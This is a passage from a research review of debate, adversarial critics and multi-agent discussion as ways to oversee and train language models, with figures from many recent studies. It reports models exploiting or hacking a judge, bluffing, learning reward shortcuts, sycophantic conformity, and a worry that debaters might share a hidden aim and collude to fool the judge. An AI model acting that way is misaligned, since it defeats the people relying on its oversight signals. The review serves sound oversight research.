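Most of the gain came from the judge hearing both sides. Verdicts were just as accurate after a single round, in which neither side could answer the other, as after longer debates.

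Having an opponent during training still seems to have discouraged tricks. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the adviser quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with a different one (correlation 0.98). The correlation for advisers was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit one particular judge. These results come from debates about a story the judge couldn't see, so they may not carry over to mathematics, where the judge can see the whole solution.

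### A protocol that the models couldn't learn

In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives probabilities for the author's subclaims instead of locating the error. This design has stronger theoretical guarantees than DeepMind's simple game. Guan and Hou tried to train models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate this way on questions about long stories. A stronger model ruled on the final subclaim in place of a person.

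They trained the critic to minimise its *Brier score*, the squared error of its probabilities. The score fluctuated without clear improvement, and the smallest critic still got only around 60% of subclaims right. The author's reward was mostly negative for the smallest model and close to zero for the larger ones. By one measure, the smallest author barely moved from its starting point, so it had hardly learned anything.

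A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The author's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic rated each of them near 0.5. Rewards that depend on such subclaims are mostly noise, so they don't indicate which of either player's choices helped.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through small adjustments to their weights, and don't regard it as a refutation of the protocol. Their evidence doesn't show that the mismatch would persist in capable models, because the models they tested couldn't yet break down a claim sensibly. The debates were also too short to test how well the protocol handles obfuscated arguments.

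### Questions without checkable answers

Developers want debate training for tasks like open-ended research, where no program can check the answer. None of the mathematics experiments tests such a task. A judge of mathematics can redo a calculation, and DeepMind's normal judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone. A judge assessing whether a research plan is sound may have no comparable way to check, and may find a persuasive falsehood much harder to recognise. The experiment with a weakened judge comes closest to testing this situation, and it produced the most bluffing.

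Without known answers, a developer would also find it harder to notice problems. Some warning signs would still be visible, such as a critic that wins almost every time or an author that writes the judge's lines. But if the author's reward is slowly rising, the author could be improving or hacking the judge, and the developer would need known answers to tell which. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of known answers, though it might share some of the judge's errors.

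The gap in ability between judge and author is also likely to grow. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both players are trying to win. They propose starting the training before models are likely to share a hidden aim and cooperate to fool the judge.

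Open questions might suit debate better in one respect. The judge at DeepMind had to rule only on the final answer, and an author can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Even after the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. If the task were to produce a sound argument, the judge could reject it for one serious flaw, which is closer to the debates in the theory.

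The experiments also provide little evidence about discovery. The DeepMind author learned to solve more problems that it hadn't seen before, even without the critic's help, but people already knew the answers to all of them. On an open research question, a more accurate reward can help only if some of the author's attempts are better than what people already know.

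## Training critics whose objections can be checked

When a critic's reward depends on a judge's verdict, the critic can be rewarded as much for inventing an error as for finding a real one. Designers can avoid this if they can use a known answer, a test run or a separate check to establish whether an objection is right. Kenton and colleagues, for example, rewarded a critic for matching known answers. The reward also has to penalize wrong objections, because a critic can catch every error by objecting to everything.

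### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a critic reads 100 drafts, of which 20 are flawed. It catches 90% of the flawed drafts, which is 18, and wrongly flags 30% of the 80 sound ones, which is 24. Of its 42 objections, 18 (43%) are right. An author that revised every flagged draft would spend more than half its effort on sound drafts and might damage some of them. If the critic flagged only 5% of the sound drafts, 18 of its 22 objections would be right, even though it was no better at finding flaws.

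The problem gets worse as the author improves. If only 5 of the 100 drafts are flawed, the original critic raises about 33 objections, of which four or five are right.

False alarms also weaken the reward when the critic trains an author. Suppose the author earns 1 when the critic accepts a draft and 0 when it objects. Sound drafts then earn 0.7 on average and flawed ones 0.1, a gap of 0.6, whereas a perfect critic would produce a gap of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general formula:

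gap = 1 − share of sound drafts rejected − share of flawed drafts accepted

This assumes that the critic's errors depend only on whether the draft is sound, so it doesn't cover an author that has found a phrase the critic always accepts.

### Corrupting correct steps

A *process reward model* is a critic that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one usually requires a fixed collection of labelled steps, so the critic may miss kinds of error that the collection doesn't include. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes APRM, a method that generates new errors during training. One model, here called the *corrupter*, takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to introduce an error that the critic won't detect. The critic reads the question, the solution so far and the step, then classifies the step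 as correct or incorrect. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B.

| The altered step is | The critic calls it | Critic's reward | Corrupter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | −1 | +1 |
| wrong | wrong | +1 | 0 |
| still correct | correct | +1 | −1 |
| still correct | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The game isn't zero-sum. In the last row both players lose, so the corrupter can't gain by leaving the step correct and drawing a false alarm.

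A false alarm costs the critic as much as a missed error. Half the steps in its training are correct ones from the worked solutions, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the corrupter. If all the corrupter's steps are wrong, the critic's average reward is

share of wrong steps caught − share of correct steps flagged

The critic in the example would earn 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and a critic that flagged everything would earn 0. The even mix of right and wrong steps matters because it keeps silence from being rewarded. If only a fifth of the steps were wrong, the same critic would earn 0.48 and one that never objected would earn 0.6, so training could teach the critic never to object.

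A program decides whether the altered step is wrong by comparing it with the original. The two steps must be similar in length and wording. The program then checks the algebra, the numbers, the units and the conditions of any theorem used. Persuasion can't affect the verdict, but this method limits training to problems that somebody has already solved.

The corrupter's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. Early on, the corrupter miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found chances of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but weighted them equally to get 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

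### What the equilibrium argument proves

Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. The corrupter's steps have a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible steps. A strategy assigns a probability to each choice, and average rewards change smoothly with these probabilities. Under these conditions, a standard theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

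Two learners can still circle an equilibrium without reaching it, as in the game where one player wants xy to be small and the other wants it to be large. APRM uses two remedies. Each player loses reward for moving far from its starting model and gains some for keeping its choices varied. Each update also takes the previous one into account:

step = h × (2 × current direction − previous direction)

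Here "direction" means the change that ordinary learning would make. In the xy game, ordinary learning drove the players away from the equilibrium. With this rule and h = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.6% of its original value after 1,000 steps.

Juneja and colleagues argue that these remedies bring the players to a unique equilibrium, but their proof is incomplete. It assumes that each player has a single best reply to any strategy of the other, and that the player's reward falls steadily as it moves away from that reply. That would be enough in a zero-sum game of this kind, but in APRM's game the penalties must also outweigh the players' effects on each other, which the paper doesn't show. The proof also applies to probabilities rather than a network's weights, and in a footnote they say they don't claim to have found the equilibrium in training.

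Even at equilibrium, the critic may be poor. If it cannot distinguish one kind of error from a correct step, the corrupter can use that error every time, and the critic can only guess.

The remedies helped. With one solver model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.9% without the bonus for varied choices, and to 79.2% without the modified update rule.

### How much the solvers gained

Juneja and colleagues tested the critic by having it guide other models as they solved problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing process reward model, and a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of unfamiliar problems.

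The published individual scores give a smaller average gain of 2.3 points across four solver models and five sets of problems. APRM did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The largest gain is 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, while the gain on JEEBench is about 3 points.

The critic also worked well as a source of training rewards. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on APRM's scores reached 58.6% on JEEBench, compared with 48.2% when rewarded only for correct final answers. This is possible because a critic that scores each step can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The result comes from one model, so it may not hold in general.

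APRM often missed errors in which a theorem is used where its conditions don't hold. For example, it accepted the use of a test for alternating series on a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. The researchers suspect that the corrupter rarely managed to produce such errors, which would mean that the critic learned to detect only the kinds of errors the corrupter could produce.

### Less direct signs of an error

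*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic without a program that compares steps. After a corrupter alters a step in a solution, another model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the corrupted one. The corrupted step counts as wrong only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the corrupted version. The critic then gets +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the corrupter gets the opposite. The critic also trains on correct steps and loses reward for flagging them.

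The check is imperfect, since a true but confusing step might derail the solver, and a wrong step doesn't count as wrong if the solver can recover from it. The critic's average accuracy on the ProcessBench benchmark still rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds. Results on PRM800K, a collection of human-labelled steps, show how false alarms changed. The last column assumes that a fifth of the steps are wrong.

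| Training | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Objections that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% | 37% |
| After round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 35% |
| After round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 43% |

The first round mainly made the critic more suspicious. The second reduced false alarms at the cost of missing more errors.

The two players also had to be fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the corrupter fooled the new critic only 13% of the time, and adding data from those games lowered accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers instead used games between the new corrupter and the original critic, which the corrupter won 32.5% of the time, and reached the final accuracy of 77.7%.

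Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, train the critic together with an author that solves problems. They split each solution into passages, which end where a new line of thought begins or at about 320 tokens, and the critic marks each one as sound or unsound. The author's reward is

1 if the final answer is correct + share of passages the critic approves

The critic earns a reward for distinguishing the author's passages from passages in reference solutions, as in a GAN. It earns a second reward, weighted half as much, when its marks match whether the final answer is correct.

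On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, accuracy rose after training from 54.0% to 61.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures compare each model with itself before training, so some of the gain may come from the reward for correct answers rather than from the critic.

This design offers little protection against false alarms. Suppose a solution has ten passages, and an error in one of them makes the final answer wrong. A critic that flags only the faulty passage matches the outcome on one passage out of ten, while a critic that flags every passage matches it on all ten. The GAN-style reward can also encourage the critic to flag a sound passage only because its style differs from the reference solutions. Liu and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, a critic that becomes too generous.

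*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) initially used a critic that judged only style. The critic had to distinguish a model family's genuine reasoning from imitations written by a model larger than itself. Within a few hundred training steps, it had learned shortcuts that worked on new examples but gave the writer nothing useful to learn from. Wang concluded that a smaller model can't judge a larger one, and switched to a critic at least as large as the writer.

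A small critic may be enough if its reward depends on correctness, but a reward for recognising style is easier to earn with shortcuts. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter author model improved with a critic of only 1.5 billion parameters, although known answers also contributed to the author model's reward. In APRM, an 8-billion-parameter critic did better with a 13-billion-parameter corrupter than with an 8-billion-parameter one, though the larger corrupter came from an older generation and may not have been more capable.

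### Tests that break programs

A critic of computer code can object by writing a test. In Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, a single model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs meant to make them crash or run forever. For each problem it writes 16 programs and 16 inputs, and the computer runs every combination. Training then treats the inputs as follows:

- An input that breaks some of the programs becomes more likely.
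- An input that breaks none becomes less likely.
- An input that breaks all of them is discarded, because it is probably invalid.

Discarding an input removes the reward for a false alarm but doesn't penalise the false alarm. It also loses any valid input that exposes a bug in all 16 programs. A crash test can't detect a program that runs without crashing but prints the wrong number, so ACE also uses tests with known outputs when it selects programs to train on.

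Across two models and three benchmarks, ACE's success rate on a single attempt ranged from 0.7 points below the best comparison model to 5.4 points above it. Overall, the results support the method, although the gain of 3 to 7 points given in the paper's summary is somewhat overstated.

*AdverMCTS* (2026) looks for inputs on which programs give different outputs, and a separate check rejects invalid inputs. If a problem has only one right output for each input, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, even when nobody knows that output. A bug that all the programs share produces no disagreement, so it goes unnoticed.

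Code-A1, a system by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, uses separate models for programs and tests. If one model wrote both and could see its own programs, it could raise its reward by writing easy tests. The separate tester can safely read each program and look for its particular weaknesses. For each test it must also predict the right output, which the software checks against a known solution. Its reward is

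α × share of valid tests + (1 − α) × difficulty

The difficulty is higher when the program fails more of the tests. With α = 0, the tester was not penalized for false predictions, and its combined score for accuracy and bug-finding was 3.94, compared with 7.14 at α = 0.5. With α = 1, the tester wrote trivial tests.

In one task, a program had to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. One program passed all the human-written tests, but the trained tester tried the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and exposed a fault in how the program handled duplicates.

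Programs scored slightly higher on average with Code-A1 than with human-written tests, at 56.95% against 56.23% for the smallest model and 70.72% against 70.37% for the largest. The main benefit of Code-A1 is therefore that it needs fewer human-written tests, although it still needs a known solution to each problem.

### Checking the objection itself

Mathematical proofs are harder, because a critic can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. If a proof deserved 0 because of a circular argument, the critic could earn full reward for giving it 0, even if it justified that score with an invented arithmetic mistake.

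They therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score. The critic's reward became

(1 − distance from the expert's score) × quality of the critique

This leaves out a third factor, for following the required format. Because the terms are multiplied, an invented fault can reduce the critic's reward to zero even when its score is right. The average quality rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores became no less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and the reward, so part of the rise could be judge hacking.

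The author must also assess its own proof. The proof's score contributes 76% of the author's reward, and an accurate, well-founded self-assessment contributes the other 24%. An author whose proof is worthless can still get 0.24 by correctly explaining why, but gets nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks replaced human labels. The system criticised each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to test the reported faults. It labelled a proof correct if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, so a flawed proof could enter the training data as correct if the models consistently missed its mistake.

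*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) extends the idea by comparing each fault a critic reports with experts' notes and counting the false ones. The result can also serve as a training reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to critics that assess images.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that divides verification between two roles. A *proposer* searches the whole solution and its parts for possible errors. A *validator* then judges whether each objection identifies a substantial error, a minor one or none. OSVerify rejects a solution if the validator confirms any objection often enough over 16 attempts.

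A reliable validator becomes more important as the critic searches harder for errors. If the validator wrongly confirms 3% of objections to sound proofs, ten independent objections per proof would lead to the rejection of 26% of sound proofs. Nie and colleagues trained the validator on real and false objections, counting every objection to a valid solution as false.

They then measured how many invalid solutions OSVerify could reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The table shows results for problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The last column applies their formula for experts' workload to a case where 5% of all solutions are valid.

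| Method | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions an expert reads per valid one found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 |

On research-level problems, the three rejection rates were 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3%. All these figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same problems they tested on.

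With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections. Nie and colleagues also paired OSVerify with a system that writes proofs, and the two systems settled three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality. OSVerify contributed by filtering out failed attempts, while the other system came up with the proofs.

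### Rewarding the improvement

A critique can be correct and still not help the author, so an alternative is to reward critiques according to what happens when the author revises. *ReCrit* (2026) does this on questions with known answers. It gives the largest reward when the author corrects a wrong answer and a smaller one when the author keeps a right answer. It gives the largest penalty when the author changes a right answer to a wrong one and a small penalty when the answer stays wrong. A false alarm is therefore penalised only if it misleads the author.

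Essays and research reports have no answer key. Rewarding the critic for the quality of the revision can be misleading, because a capable author model may improve its draft while ignoring the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found that larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly but that led to little extra improvement on average. The revision improved much more when the same critique was given to a larger author model.

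The critic's reward, TAIScore, comes from a judge model that reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. The judge rates from 1 to 10 whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the author acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. An invented fault should therefore score badly even if the revision is better for other reasons. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft for the same author, so differences in score depend mainly on the critiques.

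An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way led to better revisions than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. Training the author on the successful revisions, and updating the critic as the author changed, raised the author's score on a writing benchmark from 72.33 to 76.72. But the training reward is still a judge's opinion, so the critic could learn to suggest conspicuous changes that the judge likes, and no answer key can show whether the text improved.

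## Agents that argue among themselves without a judge

In multi-agent discussion, the agents have no known answer, test run or judge to show whether a criticism is right, so they have to decide among themselves. Most such systems don't reward agents for refuting one another.

Their results are still relevant to systems that reward refutation, because in both kinds an agent reads an argument against its answer and has to decide whether to change that answer. Criticism is useful only if the agent sometimes changes its answer, but if it always does, a mistaken critic can make it abandon a correct one. Discussion shows how models make this decision when nothing outside the group corrects them.

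### How a discussion works

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave each question to several copies of ChatGPT, usually three. Each copy first answered alone. It then received the others' answers and reasoning as "additional advice" and wrote an updated response, a step that can be repeated. The copies almost always ended up agreeing, and later systems take a majority vote when they don't.

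In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy arrived at 225 gems by trial and error. The other calculated that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first copy accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, both answered 595.

With three agents and two rounds, discussion solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a vote without discussion and 67.0% for a single agent. On school mathematics the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%, in the same order. Sometimes every agent was wrong at first and the group still found the right answer, which can't happen with a vote. But the vote used three answers and the discussion at least six, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of arguing from that of extra computation.

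### Why discussion may leave the average unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that most of the improvement credited to debate comes from voting. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief is like a bag of counters, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent with six counters for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, it adds a counter of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

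Suppose five such agents read each other's answers. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected belief is

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%

In one discussion, the agent might see five right answers and rise to 73%, or see none and fall to 40%. Over many discussions these changes balance out. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, a *martingale*.

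The proof assumes that each agent listens to others who are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. More importantly, it assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. An agent that could recognise a good argument would add more counters for the right answer than a head count would give. The theorem therefore shows only that discussion adds nothing on average if agents treat arguments as votes.

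A vote, in contrast, changes the odds of a correct answer. Suppose five independent agents vote on a question with two possible answers. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Neutral discussion doesn't change the agents' average accuracy in either case. If it ends in unanimity, the group is therefore right 60% of the time in the first case, which is worse than an immediate vote, and 40% in the second, which is better.

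When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can help even if the agents are usually wrong. If five agents answer independently, and each is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over four wrong answers, their most common answer is right about 55% of the time, with ties broken at random.

Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven tasks and found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote among five agents 76.9%, and the best form of discussion 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

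They also tried changing the process to favour correct answers. Freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct raised the Qwen model's accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A practical substitute, freezing answers that matched the majority, reached 75.2%, slightly below the plain vote.

### Votes that cost as much as the discussion

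A *budget-matched vote* takes a majority over independent answers that together use as much computation as the discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared discussion with this kind of vote for 23 models, most of them small. Three agents discussing for three rounds write nine answers, so the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions.

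| Task | One agent | Discussion | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single agent on the last three tasks, but no higher than the vote. On common sense, the vote did significantly better. Because agents in a discussion have to reread each other's answers, discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote and took 1.6 times as long.

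Some earlier comparisons may have understated how well discussion performs. Ferreira and colleagues found that long discussions can exceed a model's configured text limit, causing agents to return empty answers that count as wrong. In one set of comparisons, discussion scored 1.84 points below the vote. When the researchers raised the limit for the affected models, the gap fell to 0.06.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares discussion with isolated self-correction, because a vote of independent answers gives agents no chance to reconsider. Teams of ten identical agents revised their answers over three rounds and then voted. In discussion, agents read each other's reasoning, while in self-correction each saw only its own previous answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on 100 hard academic questions, accuracy was 66.7% with self-correction and 60.7% with discussion. Agents that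 read reasoning about unrelated problems reached 65.0%, so relevant arguments did no better than irrelevant ones. Discussion used nearly three times as many tokens as self-correction.

Another model, Ministral-3-8B, did much worse on hard arithmetic after discussion (20.7%) than after self-correction (48.3%). For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The agents saw each other's reasoning shortened to at most 140 tokens, which may have removed the steps they needed to check.

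Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, show why a changed answer is poor evidence of persuasion. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions and looked at those on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider these questions alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers and were then right 42.2% of the time. When they read one another's reasoning instead, they were right 45.9% of the time. But when the copies voted, both methods scored 77.35% over all the questions, because each got 107 questions right that the other got wrong. Discussion used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

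### A result in favour of discussion

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a different conclusion with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. On 1,000 questions, a single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With comparable compute, voting reached at best 68.7% and discussion at best 70.0%. *Mixture-of-agents* did best, at 71.4%. In this method, several copies of the model write drafts, more copies read the drafts and write improved ones, and a last copy combines those into a final answer.

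Part of the conflict arises because Wunderlich and colleagues measured compute by estimating running time instead of counting tokens. A model can read a long text in one pass but has to write one token at a time, so rereading the discussion adds many tokens but relatively little time.

Discussion's lead of 1.3 points is also small compared with the uncertainty of about 3 points in each accuracy figure. The researchers compared the best of several discussion set-ups with the best vote, and trying more set-ups creates more chances of a lucky score. The larger lead of mixture-of-agents is easier to explain, because a copy that reads several drafts can combine correct steps from each, whereas a vote can only choose among finished answers. But combining drafts doesn't require any agent to challenge another.

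The two studies offer little evidence that long arguments help. Wunderlich and colleagues got their best discussion results with only two rounds. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. Reading other answers once may still be worthwhile for some models.

### Giving way to the majority

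Agents can change their answers because of how many others disagree with them. Hao and colleagues tested this by controlling the answers that each agent saw from four others. Agents were right 5.6% of the time when none of the four answers was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. A single correct agent therefore rarely persuades the others when three agents are wrong.

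This tendency resembles *sycophancy*, a model's habit of agreeing with whoever it is talking to. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause. Instructions that made the agents more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

Giving way to another agent sometimes helps. Hao and colleagues identified 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted another agent's answer after seeing it. Of these changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

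Such changes can cancel out even when agents correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandon right ones. On the hard academic questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers during discussion and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. If they started with 57% of answers right, as a single agent did, they would lose about 7 percentage points and gain about 8. The agents also agreed more after discussion, when an average of 90% of a team gave the most common answer, compared with 82% after self-correction.

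An agent that changes its answer under pressure may also retain information that points to its old one. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, had models complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". The model has to work out that the country is Spain, because nobody mentions it. After the model answers Madrid, three scripted agents say Rome. Across many such questions, the share of agents that switched to the false answer ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

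The researchers then decoded the models' internal activity at the moment of the second answer. In three of the four models, agents that had switched still represented the original link, such as Spain, clearly more often than an unrelated one. When the researchers hid the agents' first answers from them, this was true of all four models. Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5-4B switch 89% of the time instead of 8%. The decoding results suggest that a unanimous answer can overstate how much the agents agree, although a representation of Spain doesn't prove that the model still believes the answer is Madrid. Recording each agent's answer before the discussion at least preserves the evidence of dissent.

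Who makes up the majority also matters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents adopted wrong answers more readily from agents presented as members of their own group than from outsiders.

### Errors that copies share

Even without any pressure to conform, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for how many independent answers a group of N agents is worth when their answers have correlation ρ:

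effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. Discussion tends to raise the correlation, because the agents base their next answers on the same text.

Shared errors also make it hard to tell when a discussion is needed. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a vote of three answers with a discussion between two agents that ended in a moderator's verdict. With Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions that required combining several facts, discussion corrected 47 wrong votes and turned 37 right ones wrong.

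In 17 of the 47 corrected cases, all three votes had agreed on the wrong answer, and in another 14, two of the three had. Together these make up 66% of the corrections. The paper's summary describes them all as unanimous, but its table shows that only the 17 were. When all three votes differed, discussion corrected 16 answers and made only two correct answers wrong. Holding a discussion only when all three votes differ is therefore fairly safe, but it misses about two-thirds of the errors that discussion could correct. Some of the corrections may come just from asking again, because GPT-4o often changed its answers when it reconsidered them alone.

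The task also matters. On school mathematics, the same discussion method reached 60.7% with Llama, far below the 83.3% of the vote.

### Mixed teams and assigned roles

Different models should share fewer errors, and Ferreira and colleagues found that mixing them helped agents correct one another. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of first-round majorities that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But voting was slightly more accurate than discussion. Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. Larger teams, with five agents and four different models, did about as well as votes with the same budget.

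Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier studies, including one by Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported benefits from mixing models. The choice of comparison might explain some of the difference, because a mixed team can outperform a vote among copies of one model without outperforming a vote among its own members.

Giving copies of one model different personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered the average accuracy of their discussions from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy more than three very different ones, so variety wasn't the cause. Playing any role seems to make a small model less accurate, and the drop was smaller for more capable models.

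Telling agents to disagree changes what they write more than what they conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Each turn, the prompt instructed them to seek common ground, be neutral or stress-test the other's position. Agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of turns when told to seek common ground, and in 10 to 19% when told to stress-test. At the end, they still chose their original option in 92 to 97% of cases.

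These agents seem much more stubborn than the ones that gave way to a majority, but they faced only one or two others, and the questions had no right answer. Each discussion also mixed friendly and hostile turns, so the experiment doesn't show what constant opposition would do. It also can't show whether assigned dissent improves accuracy.

Making agents resist persuasion can also keep them from correcting their mistakes. Hao and colleagues tried a safeguard that discouraged agents from adopting others' answers. It blocked both helpful and harmful changes, and accuracy didn't measurably improve.

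Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argue that discussion is most valuable on questions where any position could be overturned by a better argument. In their system, each agent keeps a list of its assumptions, evidence and claims, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. No claim can be stronger than its weakest support, so a successful attack on one assumption weakens everything that depends on it. The agent tries to maximise the strength of its overall position:

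strength = average strength of claims × n / (n + 1), where n is the number of claims

This makes the effect of an objection easy to trace, but it also rewards adding claims. One claim with a strength of 0.8 gives a total of 0.4, while four such claims give 0.64, even if the extra three add little new information. An adjudicator and the other agents' attacks are supposed to keep the ratings accurate, but without a known answer, it is hard to check whether a stronger position is closer to the truth.

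### Training a model on its own disagreements

A discussion doesn't change the agents' weights, so anything they work out is lost when their context is cleared. Du and colleagues suggested using discussions as training data, which could make the improvements last. Liu and colleagues developed a method that trains a model to compare its own conflicting solutions.

Their theory adds a second source of belief to the bag of counters. Besides counting the answers it reads, an agent adds counters according to its own assessment of the arguments, which they call *private critique*. Suppose the agent that started at 60% adds five counters this way and puts four of them, on average, on the right answer. Its expected belief becomes

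(6 + 3 + 4) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 65%

If the agent put only three of the five on the right answer, its belief would stay at 60%. So discussion helps only if agents' assessments of arguments favor the right answer more than their existing beliefs do. Even then, the gains shrink each round, because each new assessment is a smaller share of the growing bag.

To improve this ability, the researchers had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The software picked one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, then showed both to the model in random order. After comparing them, the model wrote four or eight new solutions. Training rewarded each solution from both stages according to whether its final answer matched the known answer.

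The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same collection of problems. "Alone" is a single agent's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. "Gain from discussion" is how many points of accuracy one exchange among five agents added to their initial vote.

| Model | Alone, ordinary training | Alone, with comparisons | Gain from discussion, ordinary training | Gain from discussion, with comparisons |
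|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% | 32.3% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 52.4% | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 56.3% | −0.6 | 4.9 |

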